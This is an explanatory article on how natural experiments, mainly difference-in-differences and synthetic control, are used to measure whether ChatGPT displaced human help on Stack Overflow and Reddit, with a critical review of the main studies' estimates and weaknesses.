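# Natural experiments on online communities as evidence of AI displacing human help

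## What it would mean for AI to displace human help, and how a natural experiment measures it

Since the early days of the web, people have used it to ask strangers why a program will not run, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or how to get through the first months after a death. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce written replies. ChatGPT could answer many of the same questions in seconds and in private. Researchers have since tried to find out whether AI displaces human help, meaning that people get from an AI the help they would otherwise have sought from another person.

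Most of the evidence comes from platforms that keep dated records of who asked for what. On Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, users post questions, tag them with topics such as a programming language, and vote on one another's answers. Reddit is a collection of single-topic communities whose members mostly write under pseudonyms. Some of these communities offer legal, medical or financial advice, some are for people dealing with grief or addiction, and many are about hobbies such as knitting. On freelance markets, clients advertise jobs such as translating a text or designing a logo and pay a person to do them. On online counselling sites, people describe a personal problem and read replies from counsellors or other users.

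### Informational and emotional support

People value replies for quite different reasons across these communities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, distinguish informational from emotional support, a distinction that goes back to Cutrona and Suhr's 1992 research on support between spouses. People value informational support for its content, such as a fact, a diagnosis or a procedure. They value emotional support as recognition or comfort, often because a particular person chose to give it.

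A chatbot that gives the right procedure on demand directly substitutes for a stranger who would have typed out the same steps. It is less clear whether it can replace someone offering comfort. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people rated the same supportive message as less helpful once they knew an AI had written it. But some people may find it easier to confide in a machine that does not judge them, in which case the most private requests could be among the first to disappear from human forums.

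Many posts ask for both kinds of support. Someone who writes to a legal forum may want to know the filing deadline for a divorce and also to hear that others have come through one. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore sorted whole communities by what a satisfying reply would look like. Their sorting is a rough measure of exposure, meaning how well an AI could supply the help that a community, topic or job provides. Much of the research needs such a measure because it compares places with high exposure to those with low exposure.

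Under this definition, displacement does not depend on how good the help is. A person who asks a chatbot instead of a forum has replaced human help with AI help, even if the chatbot's answer is worse.

### Changes that resemble displacement, or hide it

The records contain counts of posts, jobs or messages. Displacement would lower those counts, but so would changes unrelated to AI.

Human help may move to another site. If programmers leave Stack Overflow for a chat server where other programmers answer them, the number of posts on Stack Overflow falls, but people still help each other as much as before. A researcher who counts posts on only one site cannot distinguish this from displacement by AI. Counting posts on the sites people likely moved to can help, but private chat groups leave no public record.

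People may also stop needing the help because a software company fixes a confusing feature, a programming language goes out of fashion, or a search engine leads them to an answer that somebody wrote years ago. Ibrahim and Zaki think search is a plausible reason why Reddit communities for casual curiosity were shrinking before ChatGPT existed. A borderline case is when AI prevents the problem. For example, a programmer might have a model write some code and so avoid an error that would have come up in handwritten code. This is displacement only if the programmer would have taken that error to another person rather than fixing it alone.

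Displacement can also happen without a visible fall in activity, because AI may lead people to ask each other more questions, or better ones. A model can help someone phrase a question or rule out the easy answers before posting. New technology also raises new questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates that Stack Overflow posts about CUDA rose after ChatGPT's release, though the rise was not statistically significant. CUDA is Nvidia's interface for running computations on graphics cards, and AI developers use it heavily. In paid work, the evidence review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that demand on online labour markets fell by 20 to 50% for skills such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-specific work grew.

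A forum's question count therefore shows only the net change. If a forum lost 200 simple questions to ChatGPT and gained 200 harder ones because of it, the count would stay the same, so a flat count is weak evidence that nobody switched to ChatGPT.

### Why researchers look for events

The definition is difficult to apply because it depends on what people "would otherwise have sought". Nobody can observe how many questions a forum would have received in 2023 if ChatGPT had not existed.

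A difference in posting between people who use ChatGPT and people who do not may not be caused by ChatGPT. People choose whether to use it, and those who do may differ in their work, skill or curiosity, any of which could also affect how often they post. The 2024 Stack Overflow study includes such a comparison, based on a survey of developers, and adjusts for age, education, experience and other traits, but still does not treat the result as causal. A randomised experiment would remove the problem, but researchers cannot withhold ChatGPT from a random half of the world's programmers.

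To study whether AI displaces human help, researchers use natural experiments, which are events they did not arrange that change access to AI more for some people or communities than for others. They have most often used ChatGPT's release, which has an exact date that the forums had no part in choosing. They have also used Google's introduction of AI-written summaries in its search results and bans on ChatGPT.

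ChatGPT's release reached most of the world at once, so researchers seldom have a completely unaffected group to compare against. They settle for groups with less exposure, such as people in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, or hobbyists who mostly post photographs of their projects.

Besides the date of an event, researchers need an estimate of how the number of posts would have changed without it. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole difference to the event, even if posting was already declining. On Stack Overflow, weekly posts fell from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to roughly 60,000 in 2022, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Comparing posts before and after almost any date in those years would have shown a loss, even without a chatbot. Research designs differ mainly in where they get the estimate of what would have happened without the event.

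### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences design uses a comparison group to estimate how the affected group would otherwise have changed. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular design for drawing causal conclusions without an experiment. The researcher measures how much each group changed from before to after the event, then subtracts the comparison group's change from the affected group's. Anything that moved both groups equally, such as a public holiday, cancels out.

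In practice researchers get the estimate from a regression:

log Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + β·Dₛₜ + εₛₜ

Here Yₛₜ is the number of posts in community s during week or month t. αₛ is a constant for each community, which accounts for some always being larger than others. γₜ is a constant for each period, which accounts for anything that affects all communities together. Dₛₜ equals 1 for affected communities after the event and 0 otherwise, and εₛₜ is the remaining noise. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted this equation to weekly posts, and Ibrahim and Zaki fitted a close variant to monthly ones.

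Because the outcome is a logarithm, β is in log points and corresponds to a proportional change of e^β − 1. The two numbers are almost equal when β is near zero, so a β of −0.05 is a fall of about 5%. They differ more as the effect grows, and a β of −0.5 is a fall of 39%.

Roth, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What’s Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the conditions under which β equals the average effect on the affected group. The central assumption, parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed alike had the event not happened. They may differ greatly in size, as long as they would have grown or shrunk at the same pace. People must also not have changed their behaviour in anticipation of the event, and the event must not have affected the comparison group. Nobody can check parallel trends directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without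 the event.

### An invented example

Suppose a programming forum receives 1,000 questions a week in the spring before ChatGPT's release and 800 a week in the spring after it. A comparison forum, on a subject that ChatGPT handles badly, falls from 500 to 475.

| | Before | After | Change in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming forum | 1,000 | 800 | −0.223 |
| Comparison forum | 500 | 475 | −0.051 |
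| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.172 |

Since e^−0.172 is 0.84, the estimate is a fall of 16%. The raw counts can be used to check this. Questions on the comparison forum fell by 5%, so under the parallel-trends assumption the programming forum would have gone from 1,000 questions to 950. It actually received 800, which is 16% fewer than 950. Comparing the programming forum only with its own earlier count would have given a fall of 20%.

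Long before any chatbot, the programming forum was already losing 10% a year relative to the comparison forum. The two springs are a year apart, so we should expect another 10% loss even without ChatGPT, which lowers the expected figure from 950 to 855. The actual figure of 800 is only about 6.4% below that. Well over half of the apparent effect of ChatGPT was therefore a decline already under way. Even the 6.4% rests on a guess that the old decline would have continued at the same rate.

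### Placebo dates

Researchers can look up the extra fact in the example. They choose an earlier "placebo" date, when nothing happened, and run the same calculation there. The true effect at that date is zero, so any other result comes from drift between the groups or from noise. In the invented case, a placebo date one year earlier would have returned −10% and revealed the problem. Ibrahim and Zaki ran this check at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release in their study of Reddit.

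Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, made up laws at random and estimated their effects on women's wages in American states. A sound test at the 5% significance level should detect an effect of an imaginary law about one time in twenty. The conventional calculation found one for up to 45% of the laws. Wages in one year resemble wages in the year before, so a long series holds less independent information than the conventional formula assumes, and researchers who used it were far too sure of their results. Monthly post counts likewise resemble those of the month before.

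### Interrupted time series and synthetic control

Sometimes a researcher has no comparison group. An interrupted time series uses a single series and tests whether it breaks from its own earlier trend at the event. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method for health researchers, and they later restated its equation in a *Corrigendum to* the tutorial (2020):

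Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

T is the time since the series began, T₀ is the time of the event, and Xₜ is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₁ is the slope before the event, β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11% lower than expected from the earlier trend. They also note that the design is weak because a single series cannot separate a change in diagnosis from a change in health, and Italian hospitals had been adopting a new diagnostic test over the same years. They advise researchers to decide before looking at the outcome whether they expect a jump, a new slope or a delay, because trying several shapes on the same data is likely to turn up one that fits by chance.

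Synthetic control puts a comparison back, but builds it out of several series. As Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains, the researcher takes a pool of unaffected units and finds the weighted average of them that best matches the affected unit before the event. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. For an affected unit numbered 1, the estimated effect at time t is

Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

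where wⱼ is the weight on unaffected unit j. One of Abadie's examples is West Germany's income per head after reunification in 1990, set against a mixture of other rich countries. As a check, he moved the event back to 1980. The mixture tracked West Germany through the following decade, and the gap opened only around 1990, which is what a placebo date ought to show. The method struggles when the affected unit lies outside the range of everything in the pool, as a giant website would among small ones. Matching on growth rates can sometimes get round this. With only a few periods before the event, a close match may be an accident.

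### What can distort the estimates

The most common problem is that the two groups were already on different trends before the event. Researchers usually check the earlier data for this, but Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often have low power, so a study can miss a difference large enough to matter. Keeping only the analyses that pass the test also introduces bias. Roth and colleagues describe alternatives that do not require exactly parallel trends. In one, the researcher assumes that without the event the groups would have diverged no more than they had at their worst before it, and reports the range of effects consistent with that assumption.

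Spillover, an effect of the event on the comparison group, makes the estimate too low when that group also loses questions to AI, and too high when it picks up people who left the affected forum. The invented forums illustrate both cases if we leave out the earlier decline. If the comparison forum lost its 25 questions only because its own members turned to ChatGPT, it would otherwise have stayed at 500, and the true effect on the programming forum is a fall of 20%, not the estimated 16%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their figure of a 25% decline on Stack Overflow a lower bound for this reason. If instead 25 of the comparison forum's 475 questions came from people who had given up on the programming forum, the comparison forum would have fallen to 450 without them, and the true effect is a fall of only 11%.

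Simultaneous events matter when they affect one group more than the other, and several recent events on Reddit may have done so. In June 2023, many communities restricted posting to protest the company's new charges for data access. In February 2024, Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit, and in May 2024 it rolled out AI summaries above its search results. A study whose "after" period includes these months measures the effects of all these events together with ChatGPT's.

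Seasonal changes can also look like an effect of AI if a study compares autumn with winter. ChatGPT was released at the end of November, just before the year-end holidays, and students and taxpayers ask for help at particular times of year. Ibrahim and Zaki found that mismatched months would bias a comparison between informational and emotional-support communities on Reddit by about 4%. They avoided this by comparing the same six calendar months in consecutive years. This method is simple, but it does not correct for a decline that continues from year to year.

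Some studies have very few treated units, meaning communities or sites that the event affected. A study of Stack Overflow alone has one. Standard methods for calculating uncertainty assume many independent treated and untreated units, and they can perform poorly without them. Ten thousand more posts from the same site do not help much, because a redesign or rule change would affect them all. Abadie notes that a small effect on a single unit looks just like any other shock to it. Studying dozens of communities eases the problem, though communities on one platform still share an owner and a search ranking.

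Finally, ChatGPT was released on a single day, but people took it up over months and years. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of the launch. A study that stops after six months therefore measures the effect of early adoption, and its average understates whatever effect exists by the end of those six months. A longer study is harder to interpret because more unrelated events fall inside the window, communities drift further apart, and the comparison groups gradually get access to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their statistical comparison in May 2023. After that, capable models became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics, so the sites they had used for comparison no longer showed what happens without AI.

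## Stack Overflow compared with Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose four question-and-answer sites that resembled Stack Overflow but whose users had trouble reaching ChatGPT or little reason to use it. Segmentfault, a Chinese site, and the Russian-language edition of Stack Overflow serve programmers. Mathematics Stack Exchange takes questions on university-level mathematics, and MathOverflow takes questions from researchers.

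OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, Belarus, Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine or China. People there could still reach it through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, but the researchers expected the extra step to slow its spread. Mathematicians elsewhere had the same access as programmers, but ChatGPT was much less useful to them because the free version scored no higher than the 20th percentile on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

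This mix of sites helps rule out some rival explanations. If programmers everywhere had started asking fewer questions in early 2023 for some reason other than AI, posts would also have fallen on the Russian and Chinese sites. Both mathematics sites and the Russian edition belong to the same network as Stack Overflow, so a change to the network's software would have affected them too. However, all four sites are much smaller than Stack Overflow, which held about 58 million posts by June 2023, compared with 3.5 million on Mathematics Stack Exchange, 900,000 on the Russian edition and 300,000 on each of the other two. The regression gives every site equal weight, so ordinary fluctuations on a small site count as much as those on a large one.

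### A fall of 15% on average and 25% by late April 2023

The researchers counted the posts on each site, questions and answers together, for each week from January 2022 to the end of May 2023. Five sites over 74 weeks give 370 observations. In the difference-in-differences regression, the treatment variable equals 1 only for Stack Overflow, from the week of 27 November 2022 onwards.

The coefficient was −0.163 log points, a fall of 15%. Its standard error of 0.058 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 24% for the fall. The 2023 preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, gave a similar estimate of −0.170.

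The gap, estimated separately for each week, began to widen steadily about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. It levelled off at around 25% near the end of April 2023, when traffic to ChatGPT was at a peak. We should expect a slow start if programmers took up ChatGPT over several months. But it also makes the exact release date less informative, because some other change in early 2023 could have produced a similar curve.

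The 25% figure uses only the week just before the release as its baseline. That week included American Thanksgiving, when Stack Overflow was probably quieter than usual and the Russian and Chinese sites were not. If so, the figure is slightly too low.

Questions are a better measure of displacement than posts, because the people asking are the ones seeking help. Questions alone fell by only 10% (coefficient −0.105, standard error 0.060), with a 95% interval from a fall of 20% to a rise of 1%. The headline falls of 15% and 25% combine questions and answers, so answers must have fallen more than questions did. The researchers suggest that experienced users had less to gain from answering once fewer programmers were around to notice.

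### Votes, programming languages and a survey of developers

The researchers used votes to test whether ChatGPT had mostly taken careless or trivial questions, in which case the site might have lost little of value. They measured each post's score, its upvotes minus its downvotes, five weeks after it appeared. The share of questions with a negative score stayed flat after the release. The share with a positive score rose slightly for a short time as the share scoring zero fell, and the scores of answers did not change. A difference-in-differences estimate also showed no effect on votes per post.

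Votes don't measure difficulty well, though, and *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) finds that the questions still arriving have become harder. It is also unclear who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the smallest fall, 8%, among people posting for the first time, whereas Burtch, Lee and Chen found a sharp fall among new users in their 2024 study of the site.

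Programming languages offer another test, because ChatGPT should have been most useful for languages with plenty of training data. The researchers estimated how much the weekly trend in posts changed after ChatGPT's release for each of 69 Stack Overflow tags that match languages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Most trends turned downward, and Python and JavaScript were among the hardest hit. Languages with more GitHub projects tended to have larger declines, with a correlation of −0.45. The salaries of programmers who use a language made no clear difference.

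The larger measured declines for popular languages support displacement, because a general problem with Stack Overflow, such as unfriendly moderators, would not obviously drive away Python programmers faster than users of an obscure language. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured the change. They expressed posts in standard deviations to put large and small tags on one scale, and random variation is proportionally smaller in a large tag. If chance were the only source of variation, a 20% fall would equal 20 standard deviations for a language with 10,000 posts a week and only 2 for a language with 100. Popular languages could then look harder hit even if every language lost the same share. In a separate difference-in-differences comparison, the researchers also found a larger decline for more popular languages than for less popular ones.

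The researchers found weaker support in Stack Overflow's May 2023 survey of 89,184 developers. Developers who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to the site every week than otherwise similar developers who did not. This is a relative difference of 2.7%, far smaller than the fall in posts. They argue that the survey understates the difference because Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so people who had come to use the site less were less likely to answer. That is plausible, but it means the survey cannot confirm the size of the effect.

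### One treated site

The 370 observations include only one treated site, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT also includes the effects of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow, as Ibrahim and Zaki point out. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, for example, Stack Overflow banned posts written by it, which may have reduced the number of answers. American technology companies were also laying off tens of thousands of people that winter, some of whom would otherwise have run into programming problems at work. The layoffs would have affected the mathematics sites much less.

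The reported margin of error does not cover this risk. The researchers clustered their standard errors by month, which allows for a shock that hits all five sites in the same month but assumes that each month is independent of the next. If one event had depressed posting on Stack Overflow from December to May, the calculation would count it as six separate pieces of evidence. Much the same problem made the imaginary laws in Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan's study so often seem to have effects.

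The usual remedy is to cluster by site, but this does not work well with five sites, only one of them treated. A cruder check is to pretend that each site in turn was the one affected by ChatGPT, then see whether Stack Overflow has the largest fall. Even if it does, this would happen by chance one time in five, far more often than the conventional standard of one in twenty. Statistical significance therefore adds little with so few sites, and the case for a real effect has to rest on how large the fall was, when it happened and which programming languages it hit.

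A further concern is that Stack Overflow's weekly posts were already falling by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2022. The midpoints of the study's "before" and "after" periods are roughly eight months apart, so if the comparison sites had held steady, the old decline alone would have produced a gap of about 7%, nearly half of the 15%. The result held when the researchers added a separate time trend for each site, based on its growth since 2018, and when they started the data in January 2019 instead of January 2022. They also estimated the gap for each week before the release to see whether it was already widening.

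The two periods also cover different parts of the year. The period before the release runs from January to November and the period after it from December to May, so only the first includes the summer. If mathematics students ask more questions in term time, the mathematics sites would have been busier in the second period for reasons unrelated to AI, which would exaggerate Stack Overflow's relative fall.

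### Why the researchers call 25% a lower bound

Some Russian and Chinese programmers undoubtedly used ChatGPT through a VPN. The researchers could not observe how many, but they note that VPN use jumped in Italy when the country blocked ChatGPT. Their results held when they compared Stack Overflow with the mathematics sites alone. Some mathematicians probably used ChatGPT too, despite its poor results on mathematics exams.

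Any spillover onto the comparison sites makes the estimate too low. Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell by a third, from around 60,000 to 40,000, within six months of ChatGPT's release. The drop was 25% relative to the comparison sites, which implies that those sites lost about a tenth of their own posts. By this rough calculation, ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by between 25%, if it caused none of the comparison sites' loss, and a third, if it caused all of it.

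But 25% is a lower bound only with respect to this source of error. If layoffs or another problem specific to Stack Overflow caused part of the fall, ChatGPT's true effect could be smaller than 25%.

Posting on Stack Overflow continued to fall after the comparison ended in May 2023, though more slowly. By May 2024 the site received about 30,000 posts a week, half as many as two years earlier. The researchers show these later data but did not use them to estimate AI's effect, because users of the comparison sites also had capable AI by then. A longer comparison would have subtracted AI's effect on the four comparison sites from its effect on Stack Overflow, so the estimate could have shrunk towards zero even as more people turned from human help to AI.

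### An estimate from within Stack Overflow

Xue, Wang and colleagues published two very different estimates of how much ChatGPT's release reduced questions on Stack Overflow. Their 2023 conference paper, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, estimated an average fall of 2.6%. The team's 2026 journal article, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, estimated an average fall of 14.1%, with the fall reaching 27.9% by May 2023.

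According to Ibrahim and Zaki, Xue and colleagues compared groups within Stack Overflow. Unlike a comparison with other websites, this cancels out the effect of a redesign or a loss of goodwill that reduces questions across the whole site. But it also cancels out any effect of ChatGPT that both groups share. Suppose ChatGPT cut questions by 20% in the topics it handles best and by 18% in the others. Comparing the two groups would show a fall of only about 2.4%, even though the site had lost nearly a fifth of its questions.

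The low figure in the conference paper might be due to spillover of this kind, or to a short study period, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues saw no steady decline until about eight weeks after the release. Neither abstract includes a reason for the revision. The conference paper uses one difference-in-differences analysis and the journal article uses "multiple empirical designs", so a change of method probably explains at least part of the revision.

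The later estimates are close to those from the comparison with other sites. The average falls in questions are 14% and 10%, and by spring 2023 the falls are 28% for questions in one study and 25% for all posts in the other. This agreement gives the estimates some support because the two approaches are open to different errors. The support is weaker because the team that produced the later estimates had earlier reported an effect less than a fifth as large.

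### How much of the fall began before ChatGPT

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database. *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, gives monthly and yearly counts from the tool. The busiest month was March 2014, with about 207,000 questions. *Stack overflow is almost dead*, from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, accordingly dates the start of the decline to around 2014. The yearly totals suggest a later start, since they stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017 and peaked at 2.18 million in 2016.

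Questions then fell by about 7% a year until 2019. They rose again in the first year of the pandemic, from 1.76 million to 1.86 million, with 183,000 in April 2020. Over the next two years the total dropped by 28%, or about 15% a year. Some of that drop was probably due to the end of the pandemic surge, but Stack Overflow was losing questions quickly before ChatGPT existed.

The table compares the actual totals since 2022 with what they would have been if questions had gone on falling by 15% a year.

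| Year | Questions asked | Expected at −15% a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 1,136,000 | 31% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 965,000 | 59% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 821,000 | 87% |

Stack Overflow received about 548,000 fewer questions in 2023 than in 2022. The earlier trend would account for roughly 200,000 of them, a little over a third. The 2023 total was 31% below that trend, and 37% below the trend if the slower decline of the years before the pandemic is used instead. By 2025 the choice of trend hardly matters, because the actual total is far below any plausible continuation of the old decline.

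This calculation is a crude interrupted time series, so the shortfall includes the effects of everything that changed after 2022. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against attributing the whole fall to AI, citing a strike by Stack Overflow's moderators in 2023 and later changes in the site's policy on AI-written content. The strike, which ended in August 2023, affects the yearly totals but has little bearing on the two studies, because their estimates run only to May.

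Many programmers blame Stack Overflow's moderation for the longer decline. Experienced users can close a question as a duplicate or as badly phrased, and beginners often find this harsh. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, of which 49% were closed, went unanswered or received an unexplained negative score. Such treatment could well have caused a gradual decline over a decade, but it does not explain why the decline became so much faster in 2023, unless moderation suddenly became much stricter.

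Moderation and AI may also have combined to reduce activity on Stack Overflow. A programmer who had put up with brusque replies because there was nowhere better to ask could now get an answer from ChatGPT in seconds. That is still displacement, since the programmer would otherwise have asked a person. This reluctance may also help to explain why Stack Overflow lost so much activity, since people are more likely to leave for a convenient substitute if they don't enjoy using a site.

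Some of the missing questions may also have gone to people on other sites, since many open-source projects now answer questions in their own forums or on GitHub.

### Question counts up to 2026

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports newer results from the Data Explorer, with data up to 24 October 2026. Monthly questions fell from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 17,915 in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026, a total drop of 99%.

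Published counts for the same month do not always agree. For November 2022, a nearly identical figure of about 108,600 also circulates online. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions and PPC Land gives 3,314. The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count should shrink as users and moderators delete more. Deletions cannot explain why the December 2025 figure was higher in October 2026 than in August. Still, all three counts for December 2025 are between 96% and 97% below November 2022.

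Deletion also makes the site's busiest years look less busy than they were, because older questions have had more time to be deleted. In May 2017, Stack Overflow (2017) reported over 8,000 questions on a typical day, but the surviving questions from that year average fewer than 6,000 a day. Quiet weekends explain some of the gap, and deletions probably explain much of the rest. In September 2026 the site received about 32 questions a day.

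In late October 2026, Stack Overflow's head of community responded to reports of the site's death. He or she acknowledged that AI had changed how developers behave but argued that the site's accumulated knowledge had not disappeared (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). Question counts don't measure how many people still read the old answers, which are also a form of human help.

The fall since 2023 is much larger than any in the two studies, but it is harder to interpret, partly because programmers now use AI differently. In early 2023 they mostly pasted questions into a chat window. Today many have an assistant in their code editor that writes much of the program, so some problems they would once have taken to Stack Overflow never come up.

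## Stack Overflow compared with Reddit programming communities

Programmers also help each other on Reddit, which has separate communities for many languages and tools. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that posting fell on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's programming communities. If ChatGPT took questions away from people wherever it could answer them well, posting should have fallen on both sites. Burtch and colleagues think Reddit's stronger social ties protected its communities.

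The data on posts cover October 2021 to mid-March 2022 and October 2022 to mid-March 2023. The data also include daily visits to Stack Overflow from September 2022 to March 2023.

### Visits to Stack Overflow

The researchers used a form of synthetic control to estimate how many visits Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. They took the analytics company SimilarWeb's estimates of daily traffic to the 1,000 most popular websites, then chose and weighted the comparison sites with LASSO, a regression method that keeps a few useful predictors out of many.

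Actual visits were about 1 million a day below this estimate, a gap equal to 12% of the site's traffic just before the release. SimilarWeb reported a similar drop using a much simpler comparison, with visits in March 2023 about 14% lower than a year earlier.

The traffic data cover only about 90 days before the release. With almost a thousand candidate sites and so few days to match, a close fit may be partly due to chance, although LASSO reduces this risk. That period also doesn't include Christmas, so the estimate may not account for programmers using the site less over the holidays. But the holidays cannot explain a gap that was still there in March.

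Visits mostly measure reading, so this fall may reflect displacement that question counts miss.

### Questions compared with a year earlier

Burtch and colleagues also counted the questions posted under Stack Overflow's 50 most popular tags. They compared each tag with itself a year earlier, treating 30 November 2021 as the date of an imaginary release. In logarithms, the estimate for a tag is

β = (log W₂ − log A₂) − (log W₁ − log A₁)

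where A₁ and W₁ are its average numbers of questions in the autumn and winter of 2021–22, and A₂ and W₂ are the same averages for 2022–23. Suppose questions about a language normally fall by 4% from autumn to winter but fell by 18% in the winter of ChatGPT's release. That leaves 82 questions out of every 100 where 96 would have been normal, so the estimated effect is a fall of 15%.

The journal article graphs the decline in questions but gives no average percentage. The researchers have published several estimates elsewhere. Their conference paper, *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement* (2023), estimated a fall of about 18% over the four months after the release. Their column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* gave a figure of more than 10%. The slides for a talk with the same title as the article, *The Consequences of Generative AI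 for Online Knowledge Communities* (2024), gave a figure of about 15%, or 150 fewer questions per topic each week.

Ibrahim and Zaki object that comparing communities with themselves a year earlier leaves any long-running trend in the estimate. This is only partly true of the calculation above, where a loss of the same percentage every month for two years appears in both brackets and cancels, but a decline that speeds up does not. The midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are less than three months apart, so the monthly loss would have had to grow by about 6 percentage points to produce a false effect of 15%. Before ChatGPT, Stack Overflow was losing just over 1% of its questions a month, so a gradual worsening of that decline might account for a few points of the estimated fall, but hardly for most of it.

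Events unique to the winter of 2022–23, such as the layoffs at technology companies, are a more serious problem. Studying 50 topics does not help much, because they all belong to one site and overlap. For example, a question tagged with both Python and pandas, a Python library for handling data, counts under each.

The fall in questions was largest for self-contained coding problems, in topics such as Python, CSS, SQL and pandas. Questions about Docker, the Java framework Spring, and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure fell much less. Burtch and colleagues suggest that these questions often depend on details of a company's own systems, which ChatGPT had no access to. They found broadly the same pattern in percentage terms, which suggests that popular topics did not lose more questions simply because they had more to lose.

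### No detectable fall on Reddit

The researchers then repeated the year-earlier comparison with daily posts in Reddit communities on the same subjects as the Stack Overflow tags. They found no evidence that posting fell, either on average or in the individual communities.

This result makes the layoffs a less likely explanation for the fall in posts on Stack Overflow. If the layoffs had left fewer programming problems to ask about that winter, posts should have fallen on Reddit too, unless people who had lost their jobs spent more time there.

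The evidence from Reddit is thinner, though. The researchers had no Reddit data for JavaScript, jQuery or Django, and JavaScript was among the languages with the largest declines in the four-site study of Stack Overflow. They also left out tags with no clear counterpart on Reddit. They counted all posts on Reddit but only questions on Stack Overflow, and Reddit members may also share news, show off projects or discuss their careers. If half of a community's posts were questions, a 15% fall in questions would lower the total by only 7.5%, which could be hard to detect in noisy daily counts.

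### Did social ties protect Reddit?

Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to "social fabric", the bonds between a community's members. Earlier research had described Reddit's programming communities as more sociable than Stack Overflow, where people mainly exchange information. In their column, they argue that a chatbot can often supply information but is a much weaker substitute for human connection. They advise people who run other knowledge communities to encourage members to socialise.

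But they did not measure social ties on either platform. Stack Overflow and Reddit differ in many other ways, and comparing two platforms cannot show which difference matters. Social ties seem most likely to keep regular members who recognise one another, and it is less clear why they would keep a beginner who asks a single question under a pseudonym.

Some evidence from Reddit conflicts with the idea that social ties protect a community. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Shorakaei and colleagues in which expert users became less active after ChatGPT's release in certain communities with a high proportion of loyal users, where ties should have offered some of the strongest protection.

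Reddit's looser rules are at least as good an explanation. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's strict rules lead people to take borderline questions to a chatbot. Such a question might get a friendly reply on Reddit, even from strangers. Looser rules also allow questions with no single right answer, such as which language to learn next, and ChatGPT may be a poorer substitute for people on these. If the rules are the cause, encouraging members to socialise would do little for a site that kept closing their questions.

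Some people may also have moved from Stack Overflow to Reddit, a possibility Burtch and colleagues did not test. Stack Overflow received about 109,000 questions in November 2022, so a 15% fall is roughly 16,000 a month. Suppose Reddit's programming communities received 20,000 posts a month and lost 3,000 of them to ChatGPT. If just under a fifth of Stack Overflow's missing questions went to Reddit, they would replace those 3,000 posts and Reddit would appear unaffected. ChatGPT would then have displaced human help on both platforms, but the fall on Stack Overflow would overstate the displacement there, because some people who stopped asking on Stack Overflow were still asking other people on Reddit. There is no obvious reason for such a move to begin in December 2022, although a shortage of answers on Stack Overflow might have prompted it.

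Reddit's own growth could hide a loss in the same way. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes the effect of steady growth, but not of growth that sped up in the winter of 2022–23. Curiosity about ChatGPT may have brought new people to programming communities. Ibrahim and Zaki allowed for growth across Reddit by comparing advice communities with hobby communities over the same months, and also found no decline. But only three of their 26 advice communities are general programming forums: r/learnprogramming, r/learnpython and r/AskProgramming. Even if posts in all three had fallen by 15%, the average for the 26 would have dropped by less than 2%.

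### Which users left Stack Overflow

Burtch and colleagues concluded that newer users were the most likely to leave Stack Overflow. They see this as further evidence that social ties matter, since newer users know fewer people there. But newer users also tend to ask simpler questions, which ChatGPT answers well, so we should expect the same result even if social ties play no role.

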